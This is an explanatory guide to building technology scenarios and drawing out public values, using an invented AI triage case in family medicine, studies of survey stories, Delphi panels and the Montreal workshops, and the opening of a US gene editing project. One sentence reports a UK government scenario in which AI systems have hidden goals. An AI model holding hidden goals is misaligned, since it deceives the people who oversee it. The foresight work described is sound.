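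Participants then place each driver on a chart, with importance on one axis and certainty of outcome on the other. GO-Science recommends acting now on drivers that are important and certain, and building scenarios from those that are important but uncertain, called critical uncertainties. Minor certain drivers can wait, but minor uncertain ones need watching because they may become more important. The important, certain drivers also belong in the background of all four scenarios, since a scenario that omits them is hardly plausible. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, also ranks driving forces by importance and uncertainty, after mapping how the key variables affect one another.

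Such a map helps the team choose its two axes. Two drivers that rise and fall together make a poor pair, because two of the four corners will be nearly impossible. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, asks for clear and specific extremes on each axis, but its own example for the pace of AI adoption runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". That axis ties speed to fairness, so it leaves out rapid, unequal adoption, which many people fear.

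The UK government's *Scenarios*, a script for running the workshop, allows 45 to 60 minutes to develop the axes. The groups then describe the world at each corner, name it and discuss what it would mean for them and the people they deal with. The rest of the exercise depends on the axes, and an hour is not long to choose them, so a team should try several pairs beforehand and draft a sentence for each corner.

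A scenario needs to describe both a corner and the path from today to that corner, including who did what, in which year, and why others went along with it. Most weak scenarios fail because their writers can picture the end but can't explain how anyone got there.

### An invented case: AI triage in family medicine

The following country is an invention, along with every date, figure and event in its four futures. Its health ministry is deciding whether to let family doctors' clinics use AI triage, software that asks patients about their symptoms and decides who sees a doctor today, who can wait and who can manage at home. Receptionists and nurses do this now, mostly by phone. The scoping question is what triage could look like in 2036. A workshop of doctors, nurses, patients, officials and software buyers sorts its drivers like this:

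| Driver | Importance and certainty | What the team does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer family doctors for an ageing population | Important, fairly certain | Writes it into every story |
| How much more accurate the software is than today's triage | Important, uncertain | Makes it the first axis |
| How many firms supply the software | Important, uncertain | Makes it the second axis |
| Whether patients trust the software | Important, uncertain | Lets it vary within the stories |
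| Whether patients speak or type | Minor, uncertain | Watches it |
| Growing use of online booking | Minor, certain | Leaves it alone |

The team considered using trust as an axis but decided that it would mostly depend on accuracy. The number of suppliers is less closely tied to accuracy. It is also largely outside the ministry's control, because the country is small and buys its medical software abroad, although the ministry could influence it a little through its buying rules.

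The team then defines the ends of each axis. A "large gain" means the software misses at most half as many urgent cases as staff do today, and a "small gain" means it misses nearly as many. "Many suppliers" means at least five firms whose products a clinic can switch between within a few months, and "one supplier" means a single firm serving nearly every clinic.

| | Many suppliers | One supplier |
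|---|---|---|
| **Large gain in accuracy** | A | B |
| **Small gain in accuracy** | C | D |

In scenario A, parliament passes a law in 2028 that lets approved firms train their software on anonymised hospital records, and the health service publishes a common test of triage accuracy. This lets small firms prove that their products work. By 2033 seven of them compete, and clinics drop the products that miss heart attacks. In 2036 the software misses fewer than half as many urgent cases as staff used to. But two neighbours with the same chest pain can get different advice because their clinics use different products, and the regulator has to retest each of the seven systems whenever it is updated.

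Scenario B begins the same year, when the hospitals give one foreign firm exclusive use of their records in return for free help tidying them up. The firm's software improves with every consultation, and its rivals fall behind and leave. Missed cases fall as far as in A, and patients everywhere get the same advice. In 2033 the firm doubles its price. A year later its service fails for two days, and clinics discover that few of their staff remember how to sort calls.

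Scenario C follows from cheap general-purpose AI models, which almost anyone can turn into a triage product. By 2029, dozens of firms sell one. In 2031, researchers report that the products miss nearly as many emergencies as nurses do, because patients describe their symptoms badly from home and software can't physically examine them over the phone. Clinics keep buying the products because they are cheap and available overnight. Some clinics choose the product that sends the fewest people to the doctor, and patients learn which answers will get them an appointment.

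In scenario D, the firm that already runs the appointment system in nearly every clinic adds triage at no extra charge. Clinics switch it on without comparing it with rivals. The tool is about as accurate as a nurse, and the firm has little reason to improve it. Phone queues shorten, and auditors have only one product to examine. In 2034 they find that the tool has for years rated older people's pain as less urgent than it is, in every clinic that uses it.

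The team checks each story for plausibility, relevance and challenge, preferably with readers who did not help to write it. Hopster's test of plausibility requires a known mechanism or a precedent for each step. In an early draft of D, clinics paid a single firm for software that barely helped them, and nobody could explain why they would. The team fixed this by having the firm include the software free with a system the clinics already used.

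The team tests a story's relevance by asking whether the ministry would want to know, before deciding, that it could come true. The price rise in B passes because it concerns the terms of a contract the ministry may soon sign. A subplot about the software's voice would fail. If the ministry would act the same way for the same reasons in all four futures, the axes are probably wrong.

The challenge test requires that a story contradict something the sponsor believes. The ministry had assumed that clinics would buy triage software for its accuracy, but in story C they buy it for other reasons. A story can pass the other two tests and fail this one, and sponsors rarely complain about stories that fail it.

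### When two axes are too few

The grid covers only two uncertainties, but most technologies depend on more. GO-Science itself used a different method for its *AI Scenarios 2030*, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). It took uncertainties about capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics, gave each an axis with two extremes, and wrote five scenarios. In the mildest, legal, social and safety constraints limit how far people use AI. In the most extreme, AI systems outperform human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029 and have hidden goals.

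Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations, so somebody had to choose which five to turn into scenarios. A two-axis grid is cruder, but the team has to write a scenario for all four corners, including the one the sponsor would rather leave out. For a first exercise or a small team, covering every corner is probably more useful than the extra detail.

The two approaches can also support calculation. The UK government used a version of the grid to study how society might change by 2050 and what that would mean for its net zero target. Analysts then modelled the energy system for each story and tested the results in workshops.

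### Expert workshops

The material to fill a grid most often comes from expert workshops. Participants can question one another directly, so a doctor can immediately correct an engineer's assumptions about how patients behave. GO-Science expects 10 to 20 people to need several weeks to build new scenarios and test a policy against them, but a team that uses an existing set can test its policy in a day. Officials can also take part, which both GO-Science and the veterans of the 1970s projects have recommended.

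Experts bring well-known biases to scenario building. People from similar backgrounds agree too easily, and their discussions tend to become utopian or catastrophic. GO-Science tells facilitators to ask about the downsides of a utopian future or the upsides of a catastrophic one. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) cites research that supports Nanayakkara and colleagues' concern about inventors' optimism, which in AI persists even when a system performs fairly badly. Experts can also miss how a technology would affect groups they do not belong to.

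Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. The papers came from computing's main digital library and were published between January 2015 and January 2025. In 20 of the papers, researchers made their scenarios in workshops. The reviewers note as drawbacks that workshops take time and that participants engage unequally.

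The review also found that in 21 papers, the largest group, researchers only consulted people, for example by asking them to rate or comment on a scenario. Experts alone had written the scenarios in 19 of those 21. Participants controlled the whole process in 5 papers. Non-experts wrote or evaluated scenarios in 64 per cent of all the papers, but their role was usually to react to scenarios or help with them. People are much less likely to notice that a scenario is missing than to object to one they are shown.

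The reviewers left out futures studies, law and the social sciences, so their figures describe computing and may not hold for ministries. The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was gathering people's needs and values, and the reviewers saw room for more work on regulation and policy. Two papers used language models to write the scenarios. In one, researchers generated large numbers of stories to study the effect of a policy under the EU's AI Act. This makes it easy to vary a story, but people who have experienced the situations described still need to check the results.

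### Stories from a survey

Organisers can also ask many people to write scenarios themselves. Kieslich and colleagues did this in 2023 for generative AI and the news. They paid each participant £11 to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in their own society, with characters and a plot that led to some harm. Participants were news consumers, content creators or technology developers, and each wrote about a character from their own group. The researchers added this rule after people in a trial run struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves. The best tenth of the stories, judged on how creative, specific, believable and plausible they were, earned a bonus.

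The researchers collected 156 stories. They removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed at least two signs of AI authorship, such as very fast completion, leaving 119 from 35 consumers, 41 creators and 43 developers. They sorted the consequences in these stories into ten themes containing fifty specific impacts, from job loss and hacking to polarisation and declining literacy.

All three groups wrote about jobs, politics, legal rights, education and social cohesion, but their other concerns differed. Consumers wrote more about well-being and whether they could still trust what they read, while creators gave the richest account of how the quality of journalism might decline. Security came up rarely, and mainly among developers, who also proposed most of the technical fixes. An organiser who had asked only developers would have missed much of what worried consumers.

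Participants also disagreed about remedies. When the researchers asked whether a duty to label AI-generated content would change the story, the most common answer in every group was that it would be highly effective, but 29 per cent of the creators thought it would not work at all, compared with 18 per cent of the developers and 15 per cent of the consumers. Sceptics doubted that readers would notice labels or that anyone could enforce the rule. Scenario writers can use these doubts, because each one describes a way a policy could fail.

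The sample was narrow. Of the 119 participants, 106 described themselves as white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. No one mentioned the environmental costs of AI, which experts regularly list. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the wording of the task pointed people towards the news. They also warn that the stories may not be technically, legally or socially plausible, and recommend that experts or a wider public assess them before policymakers use them.

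The 2023 task asked only for harms, but the 2024 chatbot study let writers choose which effects to describe. In it, 106 people in the United States wrote about the future of personal chatbots and explained why the effects mattered to them. Forty-seven stories described benefits to individuals, such as a lonely person finding company or a worker finishing sooner. Only 5 described a benefit to society, while 26 described harm to it, such as mass unemployment or the spread of misinformation. Scenarios that follow one satisfied user will miss these effects on society, so a story needs at least one scene that shows them.

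In the chatbot study, white writers described undesirable effects in 59 per cent of their stories, compared with 44 per cent for other writers. Writers who had at least sometimes experienced discrimination seemed less likely to describe benefits, but that difference was not statistically significant. The sample is too small to confirm either difference, and the panel left out people who cannot use an online survey or do not speak fluent English. Many of those people would find triage software hardest to use, so the invented ministry would have to reach them another way.

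A newer problem with surveys is that respondents may use AI to write their answers. Fourteen people in the chatbot study withdrew after the researchers questioned whether an AI had written their stories. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so detection software will miss more of their writing. Organisers who want people's own fears and hopes may get better material from an hour-long session in a library or clinic, with someone there to help participants.

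### The Delphi method

A Delphi study questions a panel of experts in several rounds without revealing who said what, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one. In GO-Science's version, 12 to 16 experts each suggest about ten issues, choose the ten most important from everyone's suggestions, and then score the leading ones. The process ideally takes three to six months. GO-Science advises against dropping the low-scoring issues, because some may become controversies later.

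A policy Delphi is used to find the arguments behind a disagreement rather than to reach consensus, the traditional aim of the Delphi method, so it suits scenario work better. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one on the future of AI governance in Europe. Of the 203 people invited in April 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds, 22 in the first and 19 in the second. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. Two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

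The researchers asked the panel to judge both how likely and how desirable various developments were. Strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade seemed desirable to 86 per cent of the experts, but only 28 per cent thought them likely. The experts also wanted citizens to have more say in governing AI in the EU, but thought this much less likely to happen. Most (81 per cent) expected AI to develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. The panel ranked giving regulators enough resources to enforce the AI Act first among six options for keeping it up to date. Regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision, came last, although the EU favours them.

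The panel's make-up probably affected some of these answers, as the researchers acknowledge. Only 10 per cent agreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, and a panel with more people from industry might have agreed more. The form of the questions also mattered, since several experts stressed citizen participation in their written comments, but it came last when they had to rank priorities. Ojanen and colleagues also departed from usual practice by giving the panel only general findings from the first round and by admitting newcomers to the second. As a result, the study maps opinions well but shows less about whether experts change their minds when they see one another's reasons.

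A team building a scenario grid can use such results to find the critical uncertainties. If a panel largely agrees that something will happen, as it did on the pace of AI, that development belongs in the background of every scenario, while a question that splits the panel may provide an axis. The experts were divided over whether the AI Act's risk-based approach would last, with about a quarter calling it unlikely, a third calling it likely and the rest in the middle. A shared guess can still be wrong, so the team should record what it has treated as settled.

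The three methods complement each other fairly well. In the triage case, a ministry with six months could first collect short stories from patients, nurses and developers, including people it had to visit. A small Delphi panel could then rate the drivers that emerged, and a workshop could choose the axes and write the four paths. With only a few weeks, the ministry would have to rely on the workshop alone, and should at least invite some patients to it.

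### Signs of a bad set

A set of scenarios works poorly when every reader wants to live in the same one. The other three then serve as warnings, and the discussion becomes a vote for the favourite. The triage set comes close to this, because A combines better care with a choice of suppliers. The writers therefore gave A conflicting advice and an overworked regulator. Someone who moves often or lives far from a hospital might also prefer the uniform service in B. If test readers still all chose A, the team would need to look harder for its drawbacks. Adding a disaster would not help, since readers notice when a writer is deliberately making a scenario unattractive.

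The opposite problem is that all four scenarios resemble the present. FoAM says the two-by-two technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of today. This happens because the team takes forces that people already talk about and makes them stronger or weaker. To check for this, the team can remove the dates and ask an outsider which story is set furthest from now. If the outsider cannot tell any of the stories from last month's news, the team should return to the list of drivers and look for one that nobody on the team works on.

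Other faults show up when the scenarios are written out. If two stories could swap endings without anyone noticing, the axes don't distinguish them. One scenario may be much shorter than the rest, usually because nobody believes in it. Sometimes the institution funding the exercise solves the problem in all four. Or the technology drives every event and people only react, so readers have no decisions to debate. A rewrite can often fix a thin story, but axes that move together have to be dropped, even if the workshop has already spent a day on them.

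## Drawing out public values by discussing scenarios

Once the four triage stories are ready, the ministry can take them to people who would live with the software. The facilitator asks participants to suppose that one of the stories has come true and to say how it fits with what they care about. Their answers are evidence about public values, meaning what people think their society should protect or promote when they reason as its members and not only as its customers. A patient who is angry about the two-day failure in scenario B reveals something about her attitude to depending on one firm, even if no such failure ever happens.

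Some participants will object that a scenario could never happen. The facilitator can pass the objection on to the scenario writers, who may have made a mistake, and then ask the participant what they would think if it did happen.

### From a reaction to a value

The discussion should be a deliberation, in which informed participants give reasons and may change their minds. It starts with a participant's reaction, then draws out the reason for it and the value behind that reason. Someone else then challenges the participant, who restates the value in response. For example, a fictional retired bus driver named Ruth might read scenario D, in which one firm's tool sorts the calls at nearly every clinic, and say, "I wouldn't let that thing near my mother."

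When a participant reacts to a scenario, the note-taker writes down her exact words and the event in the story that prompted them. A participant who rejects AI triage for one person in one story may not oppose it in other cases, so recording her as "opposed to AI triage" would overstate her view. Collecting a first reaction from everybody before the general discussion helps keep the first speaker from setting the tone.

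The facilitator then asks what worries her. Ruth says that her mother tells everyone she is fine, and that last winter the receptionist knew her mother's voice and fetched the doctor anyway. Summaries tend to drop this kind of anecdote. If the note-taker shortens it to "prefers human contact", Ruth sounds merely old-fashioned, and the record loses the safety check she described, which the clinic may not know it performs.

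To find the value, the facilitator suggests a wording and asks whether it is right, for example whether Ruth means that people who play down their symptoms shouldn't get worse care because of it. The facilitator has the most influence at this step, and abstract nouns do the most to distort what people meant. Lehoux and Proulx (2019), in *Deliberating as a Public Representative or as a Potential User*, report two comments on a home robot from workshops in Montreal, using pseudonyms. Fabien feared that older people would stop walking and remembering things for themselves, and wanted to remove the functions that encouraged this. Theresa, who is blind, thought the robot could give the people who help her a rest. A hasty summary could label both comments "independence", which would hide that they call for different robots.

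A young man who moved to the town last year then challenges Ruth, saying that no receptionist has ever known his voice, so the old system never protected him. The note-taker should record what the two disagree about. The young man accepts Ruth's facts and largely shares her value, but he has noticed that the old system only worked for people the clinic already knew. If nobody challenges a participant's view, the facilitator should ask for the other side, because silence may not mean agreement.

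Ruth thinks about this and restates her value. Nobody should get less care because they are bad at asking for it, or because nobody at the clinic knows them. She doesn't mind a machine if it asks twice and her mother can still reach a person. The note-taker records this with both conditions, reads it back to her, and asks the young man whether he agrees. Someone editing the report could easily drop the conditions and write "The public wants human oversight." The ministry could then meet that demand by appointing an auditor, which would do nothing for Ruth's mother.

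Ruth rejected the tool at first, but by the end she had set two requirements for it. Turning those requirements into criteria for choosing a policy is a separate step.

### Why the result can count as valid

A sceptical official may reply that this is only one woman's opinion of an invented story. Mittelstadt, Stahl and Fairweather (2015) raise a similar doubt in *How to Shape a Better Future*. They argue that research on the ethics of emerging technologies, including foresight studies and technology assessment, fails to explain the standing of its contested claims about future good and harm. Nobody can observe events that haven't happened, and even a perfect forecast would leave open whether the outcome was acceptable.

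Their answer draws on the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), who tied the validity of a moral norm to the discussion that could justify it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A statement such as Ruth's claims that something is right. People can argue for and against it with reasons, though they can't settle it by measurement.
2. Such a claim is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion where all may speak, nobody is under pressure and only the reasons count.
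3. A claim about an uncertain future can enter that discussion if its speaker translates it into terms that the others can understand and question.
4. A claim that has come through translation and open challenge therefore deserves consideration alongside other kinds of claim, although nobody knows which future will arrive.

The first two premises come from Habermas, who argued that religious citizens must translate reasons drawn from their faith into generally accessible language before parliaments and courts can act on them. Mittelstadt and his colleagues apply this idea of translation to uncertainty, so an engineer's hunch that triage software will soon outperform nurses needs translating as much as a patient's dread of the software does.

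"Valid" here means justified by reasons among the people concerned, for the time being. A claim's validity doesn't make its scenario any more likely. Ruth's claim is conditional (if software takes the first call, it should ask twice), and a new fact or an objection from someone new could overturn it.

Real discussions fall well short of the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes his ideal as inclusive discussion among equals, free of social and economic pressure. It adds that even the eighteenth-century salons where he saw this ideal "probably never fully realized" it.

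Participants also know different amounts, and most depend on the organisers to explain the technology. A patient may understand the claim that software misses half as many urgent cases but have no means of checking it. Briefings from specialists who disagree, and time to question them, would help, but an afternoon is not enough to close the gap in knowledge.

It is harder to account for people who are absent from the discussion. The premise covers everyone affected, and the patients of 2036 include today's small children. Habermas's wording allows for agreement that people *could* give, but then someone present has to guess what the absent would say. Some affected parties, such as animals, can never take part. *Public perception of xenotransplantation and its implication for policy and regulation*, a Swedish study on transplanting animal organs into people, reports that some respondents who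 had favoured the technology began to hesitate when they considered that animals cannot consent. Organisers can ask a participant to argue on behalf of a missing group, which is better than nothing. They should also state in the report who was missing and treat the conclusion as open until those people, where possible, have had their say.

Groups that discuss scenarios often don't reach agreement. Middelveld, Macnaghten and Meijboom (2022), in *Imagined futures for livestock gene editing*, held five discussions with members of the Dutch public, and none ended in a unanimous view, though the researchers hadn't sought one. When groups do agree, it may be partly out of politeness. In an experiment with Italian students, Sanchini, Songhorian and colleagues, in *Deliberation and Public Bioethics*, found that 69 per cent thought their discussion was strongly designed to seek consensus, although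 nobody had told them to reach one.

The argument is therefore more useful for finding faults in an exercise than for validating its results. If participants still disagree at the end, organisers can report which reasons stood up to challenge and which ones their proponents dropped.

### The Montreal workshops

The most detailed evidence on how people reason about scenarios comes from a single project at the University of Montreal. *Assessment of a multimedia-based prospective method to support public deliberations* (Lehoux, Jimenez-Pernett and colleagues, 2016) describes its design. The researchers imagined a shirt that reports a teenager's mental state and cognitive performance, a heart implant that destroys cells genetically likely to cause trouble later, and a robot that helps older people at home. They explained each technology in a three-minute video and wrote two short dilemmas about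 it, one facing society in 2030 and one facing a single character ten years later.

Thirty-eight people attended one of four workshops, each lasting three and a half hours. After each video, every participant named two or three desirable and two or three undesirable features of the technology, and the group then discussed how to improve it. The dilemmas went to an online forum, which ran for five weeks and drew 355 comments from 57 people, 32 of whom had attended a workshop.

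Lehoux, Miller and Williams-Jones (2020), in *Anticipatory governance and moral imagination*, analysed how the 57 participants discussed the interventions for people at genetic risk. They wanted to know whether scenarios could stimulate moral imagination, the ability to think about what may happen in the future and what should. Participants challenged key elements of the scenarios, extended the stories' technical and moral possibilities, and engaged personally with one another and with the characters. They also used the past creatively to reason about the future.

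In the workshop transcripts, a participant called Maude was so taken with the heart implant that she jokingly ordered two crates of it. Florence objected to the idea behind it of treating people for a condition that might appear in fifteen or twenty years and might not kill them. In the discussion of the robot, Fabien pointed out that people stopped memorising telephone numbers once their phones stored them. A facilitator could encourage such comparisons by asking participants what similar changes they have lived through.

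In a survey afterwards, 98 per cent of those who answered the question said the written scenarios had helped them reflect on the issues, and 85 per cent of respondents said they had discovered effects of technology they had never imagined. The researchers ran no comparison group without scenarios, so a skilled moderator and pleasant company may explain some of these results. Of the 46 people who returned the survey, 37 had a university degree and 33 were women. About a quarter said they had held back some of their views, although all of them said they had been free to express themselves.

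No official was waiting for the results, either. One participant enjoyed being able to imagine the future "freely without consequences". People may be more guarded, or more careful, when a ministry is about to act on what they say.

Of the 24 respondents who took part in both settings, 21 preferred the workshop. Only 18 of the 57 forum members replied to anyone else's comment, so an online forum is a poor place for the kind of challenge that changed Ruth's mind. However, 12 of the 43 respondents who used the forum said they had shared opinions there that they would have found harder to voice aloud. Organisers could collect written reactions first, then hold the debate in person.

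### Speaking as a citizen and as a user

Organisers have to decide whether participants should speak for themselves or for society. Theorists of deliberative democracy usually want them to speak for society, and some practitioners treat personal stories as a distraction. Lehoux and Proulx went back to the Montreal transcripts to see what each way of speaking contributed.

When participants spoke as representatives of the public, they raised matters such as social costs, privacy and legal responsibility. Jeanne thought the teenagers' shirt might keep pupils from dropping out of school, which would spare them and society a good deal of harm, while Éloïse thought it would impose a single norm of performance on everyone. When participants spoke as possible users, they added details that the general arguments had missed. After others in her group had insisted on human care, Jeanne made the idea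 of a robot look different by saying that she lived alone, that her children seldom called, and that she could die without their noticing.

Participants also moved between the two perspectives during an argument. Malik doubted that future pensioners would struggle with robots, because his son could work a phone at age two. Sarah asked whether he would rather have his son or a robot look after him in old age, and then what would happen if the robot forgot to give someone their medication.

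Both perspectives have weaknesses. A user may accept a short-term benefit whose long-term risks are unknown. Someone speaking for the public may assume that everybody shares her view, and if the others go along with her, the discussion ends too early. Lehoux and Proulx recommend asking for both perspectives, either one after the other or by inviting a counterpoint from the one the group has neglected. Their advice is a reasonable inference from good transcripts, but the study did not compare groups that used only one perspective with groups that used both.

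The Swedish research gives another reason to follow it. Some respondents who rejected animal organs on ethical grounds changed their view when they imagined their own child needing one. An exercise that asked only about the ethics in general, or only about their own child, would have missed part of what they thought. In the triage case, the facilitator could ask what participants would want when they ring at night with chest pain, and then what every clinic should have to provide. A participant may like the short queues in scenario D as a caller but object, as a citizen, to the tool rating her older neighbour's pain as less urgent.

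### How much the story should tell

A story with characters and voices may help people say what they value, but it may also leave them less to work out for themselves. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that advises on ethical questions in biology and medicine, tried out a more detailed kind of scenario at the Dubai Future Forum in 2024. *Ethical foresight in action* (2024) reports that twelve attendees split into two groups for 90 minutes. One held a standard workshop with a short factual scenario set at a single point in time. The other used the Council's moral deliberative tool, which builds on work by the ethicist Federica Lucivero. It presented the same information in a detailed timeline, with quotations from people affected by the events.

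The organisers thought the standard group's discussion often lacked depth and its recommendations lacked nuance. The second group spent longer on different viewpoints, tried to understand why people in the story reacted as they did, and proposed a wider range of policy measures. Its members said the voices made the effects easier to grasp, and that imagining the people they were making policy for gave them a "north star".

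This is very little evidence. Each method had one group of about six people, so the trial compared just two conversations. One was likely to seem deeper than the other, and the one with the tool would have come out ahead about half the time even if the tool made no difference. The groups also had different facilitators. Lucivero helped run the one that used the tool, and the people who judged the discussions knew which group had used it. The participants were futures specialists, who may get more from a complicated timeline than patients or bus drivers would. The timeline and the quotations were used together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered.

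A small trial is better at exposing practical problems, and two came up in this one. The scenarios had to be much longer, and participants struggled to digest them in the time policymakers can usually spare. One person also felt that the scenario left little more to say. The Council plans further trials with different participants. Until somebody runs the comparison with many groups, a sensible compromise is a short story that includes two or three quotations from characters who disagree and leaves the hardest question open.

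### Framing, moderation and sampling

*Towards an anticipatory public engagement methodology* (Macnaghten, 2020) addresses the other design choices, drawing on six projects that used focus groups. Its criteria cover context, framing, moderation, sampling, and analysis and interpretation. They are based on one researcher's long experience. Other teams have since used them, but nobody has tested them against alternative criteria.

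People can't easily discuss something unfamiliar in the abstract, so it helps to start with something they know. Middelveld and colleagues opened their discussions of gene-edited livestock by talking about pets or, where few participants had one, about eating animal products. The triage sessions could begin with the last time each person rang a clinic. *Situating anticipation in everyday life* criticises the habit of holding such events in research and educational buildings, because the venue can also influence who comes and which futures they consider.

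Framing is how organisers pose a question, including what they take for granted and leave out. Macnaghten advises presenting a range of existing framings. In the nanotechnology study reported in *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making* (2010), he showed British groups three: a source of scientific breakthroughs, a way of transcending human limits, and a risk that could run out of control. Each group met twice. Between the meetings, participants read about the subject, talked to friends and kept a journal. At the first session, a woman called Rochelle was delighted by the idea of an anti-wrinkle cream containing "nanosomes". A week later, after hearing how little anyone knew about the toxicity of such particles, she said she wouldn't touch it with a barge pole. If the study had ended after the first session, its organisers would have reported that she approved.

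Another way to handle framings is to ask participants to examine them critically. In *Moving beyond narrow definitions of gene drive*, Hartley, Stelmach and colleagues (2023) did this with 26 secondary-school teachers in Britain and the United States. Gene drive is a technique for making a chosen gene pass to all of an animal's offspring, so that it spreads through a wild population. The teachers considered eight phrases already in use, from "Jurassic Park" to "malaria-proof mosquitoes", and discussed who would use each one and what assumptions lay behind it. Two of them thought "malaria-proof" sounded like a guarantee. The technical phrase that gene drive scientists prefer, "to bias inheritance", was the least popular of the eight.

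Organisers also choose how open the question is. A narrow framing asks about the conditions for using a technology, while an open one asks about the problem that it is supposed to solve. In one of the Dutch groups, participants discussed editing cows' genes so that they grow no horns, which would spare them the removal of their horns. A man called Tom replied that cows with enough space wouldn't need dehorning at all. A questionnaire asking whether he accepted the edit would have had no room for that answer. The triage ministry could choose among questions like these:

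| Question | What it takes for granted | What the ministry could do with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate must triage software be before clinics may use it? | Clinics will use it, and accuracy is the main issue | Write a threshold into a rule |
| Which decisions about patients, if any, should software make? | Software is the thing to discuss | Limit its use, or refuse it |
| How should someone with a worrying symptom reach the right care? | Very little | Compare software with more nurses or longer opening hours |

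The open question gives participants the most freedom, but some answers will concern matters outside the ministry's power, and it may lead people away from the technology altogether. *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* (2008) describes a citizens' jury with two topics. The funders and organisers chose nanotechnologies, and the participants chose young people and exclusion.

Narrow framings can become a habit across a whole field. Bellamy and Lezaun (2015), in *Crafting a public for geoengineering*, trace how deliberate intervention in the climate was first presented to the public as a single topic of debate, and how others later tried to undo that framing. It is usually best to begin with the open question and narrow it later, recording when the organisers did so. The American forums on human gene editing, discussed in the next section, provide some evidence about open framing.

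The moderator keeps the group on the subject, draws out differences and makes room for quieter people. In the Dutch groups, the moderator stepped in when some participants dominated, and moved on from a topic only when the group had nothing more to say about it.

Hartley and colleagues look for groups with enough shared experience for participants to feel comfortable and enough variety for them to challenge one another. The Dutch study recruited people such as young parents and countryside dwellers, and told them only that they would discuss societal issues, so nobody came because of a strong opinion on gene editing. The Montreal team recruited partly through reading clubs, conferences and cultural events, and its participants came because the future of technology intrigued them, which probably helps to explain why so many had university degrees. Samples for this kind of work are not meant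 to be statistically representative, so the results can show what people value and why, but not how many people in the country agree with them.

### Do facilitators plant the values they find?

Because organisers make so many of the choices, critics may suspect that the values facilitators find are simply their own. Middelveld and colleagues concede that their materials inevitably shaped the conversations. Macnaghten's groups became uneasy after he showed them a sceptical framing.

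The Italian experiment tested the influence of moderators directly. Sanchini and colleagues gave 274 students reading material on genetic testing and reproduction, then randomly assigned them to 90-minute discussions. In some discussions, a supervisor only watched. In others, a "passive" moderator kept anyone from dominating or interfering with others. In the rest, an "active" moderator did this and also promoted more positive ideals of deliberation. The researchers analysed 243 students, excluding those whose early answers had shifted implausibly far. Immediately after the discussions, the three groups' views did not differ significantly. A month later, students with a passive moderator had moved further towards accepting freedom in reproductive choices than those with only a supervisor, but students with an active moderator had not moved significantly further than the supervised group.

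The result should worry organisers a little, because 90% of the students said they had not felt manipulated at all. Participants' impressions on the day therefore can't rule out an influence that appears later. The passive moderators had enforced non-interference in the conversation, and the students then moved towards non-interference as a principle for policy. The rules of the discussion may have affected its content, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. The researchers had decided in advance to count a shift towards that principle as success, but someone who wants the state to restrict such tests would see the same shift as a failure.

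Yet participants do not simply repeat what they hear. The Montreal groups disputed the scenarios, and Tom turned a question about genes into one about barns. When some of the British teachers discussed malaria-proof mosquitoes, they began to wonder whether saving lives in poor countries would increase population growth. The facilitators had certainly not suggested this idea, and it made them deeply uncomfortable, but they reported it anyway.

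Facilitators probably can't implant whatever values they like, but they do influence which values come up and how far people pursue them. No method would remove this influence entirely, because people haven't fully worked out their values beforehand. The Swedish respondents gave different answers when the scenarios changed. It is therefore better to test whether a value comes up again when somebody else asks in a different way.

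Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) urge practitioners to attend to their own framings and effects, and some simple checks can help them do so. Organisers can give two groups the same stories in a different order, or under different framings, and have more confidence in the values that both groups raise. They can hire a moderator with no stake in the technology or the method, as the Montreal team did. They can mark in the transcript who first used each value word, and set aside any that came from the moderator until a participant has made the point in her own words. They can publish the question guide and the stories so that critics can check whether these suggested values to participants. They can also ring participants a month later and read their statements back to them, since the moderators' influence in the Italian experiment showed up only at that point.

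## A complete example: human gene editing in the United States

One American project applied anticipatory governance to human gene editing, from the initial reading to policy recommendations, and its organisers published enough for outsiders to check most of the steps. Gene editing is the deliberate alteration of a person's DNA, which a technique called CRISPR made much cheaper and easier during the 2010s. Somatic editing changes cells in one patient, while germline editing changes an embryo, so the resulting person can pass the change on to any descendants. People also distinguish therapy from enhancement, such as making a healthy child stronger or cleverer, though the boundary is hard to draw.

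In November 2018, news broke that a Chinese biophysicist, He Jiankui, had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. The organisers of an international summit on gene editing condemned him. About a day later, they called for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards doing what he had done, according to Nelson and Selin (2023) in *Seven open questions in the futures of human genome editing*. Nelson and Selin argue that scientists and policymakers had long treated human gene editing as too far-fetched to plan for, and then, once CRISPR had spread, as nearly impossible to stop. This left hardly any time for the kind of discussion that Collingridge's dilemma calls for.

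The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gave about $1.6 million for a project on public deliberation about human genome editing. Baylor College of Medicine, Arizona State University and the Museum of Science in Boston ran it, and David Guston was on the team. *Public Deliberations on Human Genome Editing*, published by Arizona State's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), lists three objectives: to develop plausible futures with experts, to find out what members of the public valued and feared in them, and to write policy recommendations and take these to agencies and other policymaking groups.

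### The reading and the interviews

The team started with 133 documents on the ethics and governance of gene editing. *Framing Our Biological Futures*, the project's main report (Quach, Barlevy and colleagues, 2022), describes a literature that divides the work into laboratory research, clinical trials and general use. Writers stressed knowledge and technical capacity for laboratory research, and safety and consent for trials. Justice, public health and democratic control came up mainly with general use, when the technology is hardest to change. Nobody had settled who should represent the public at that point.

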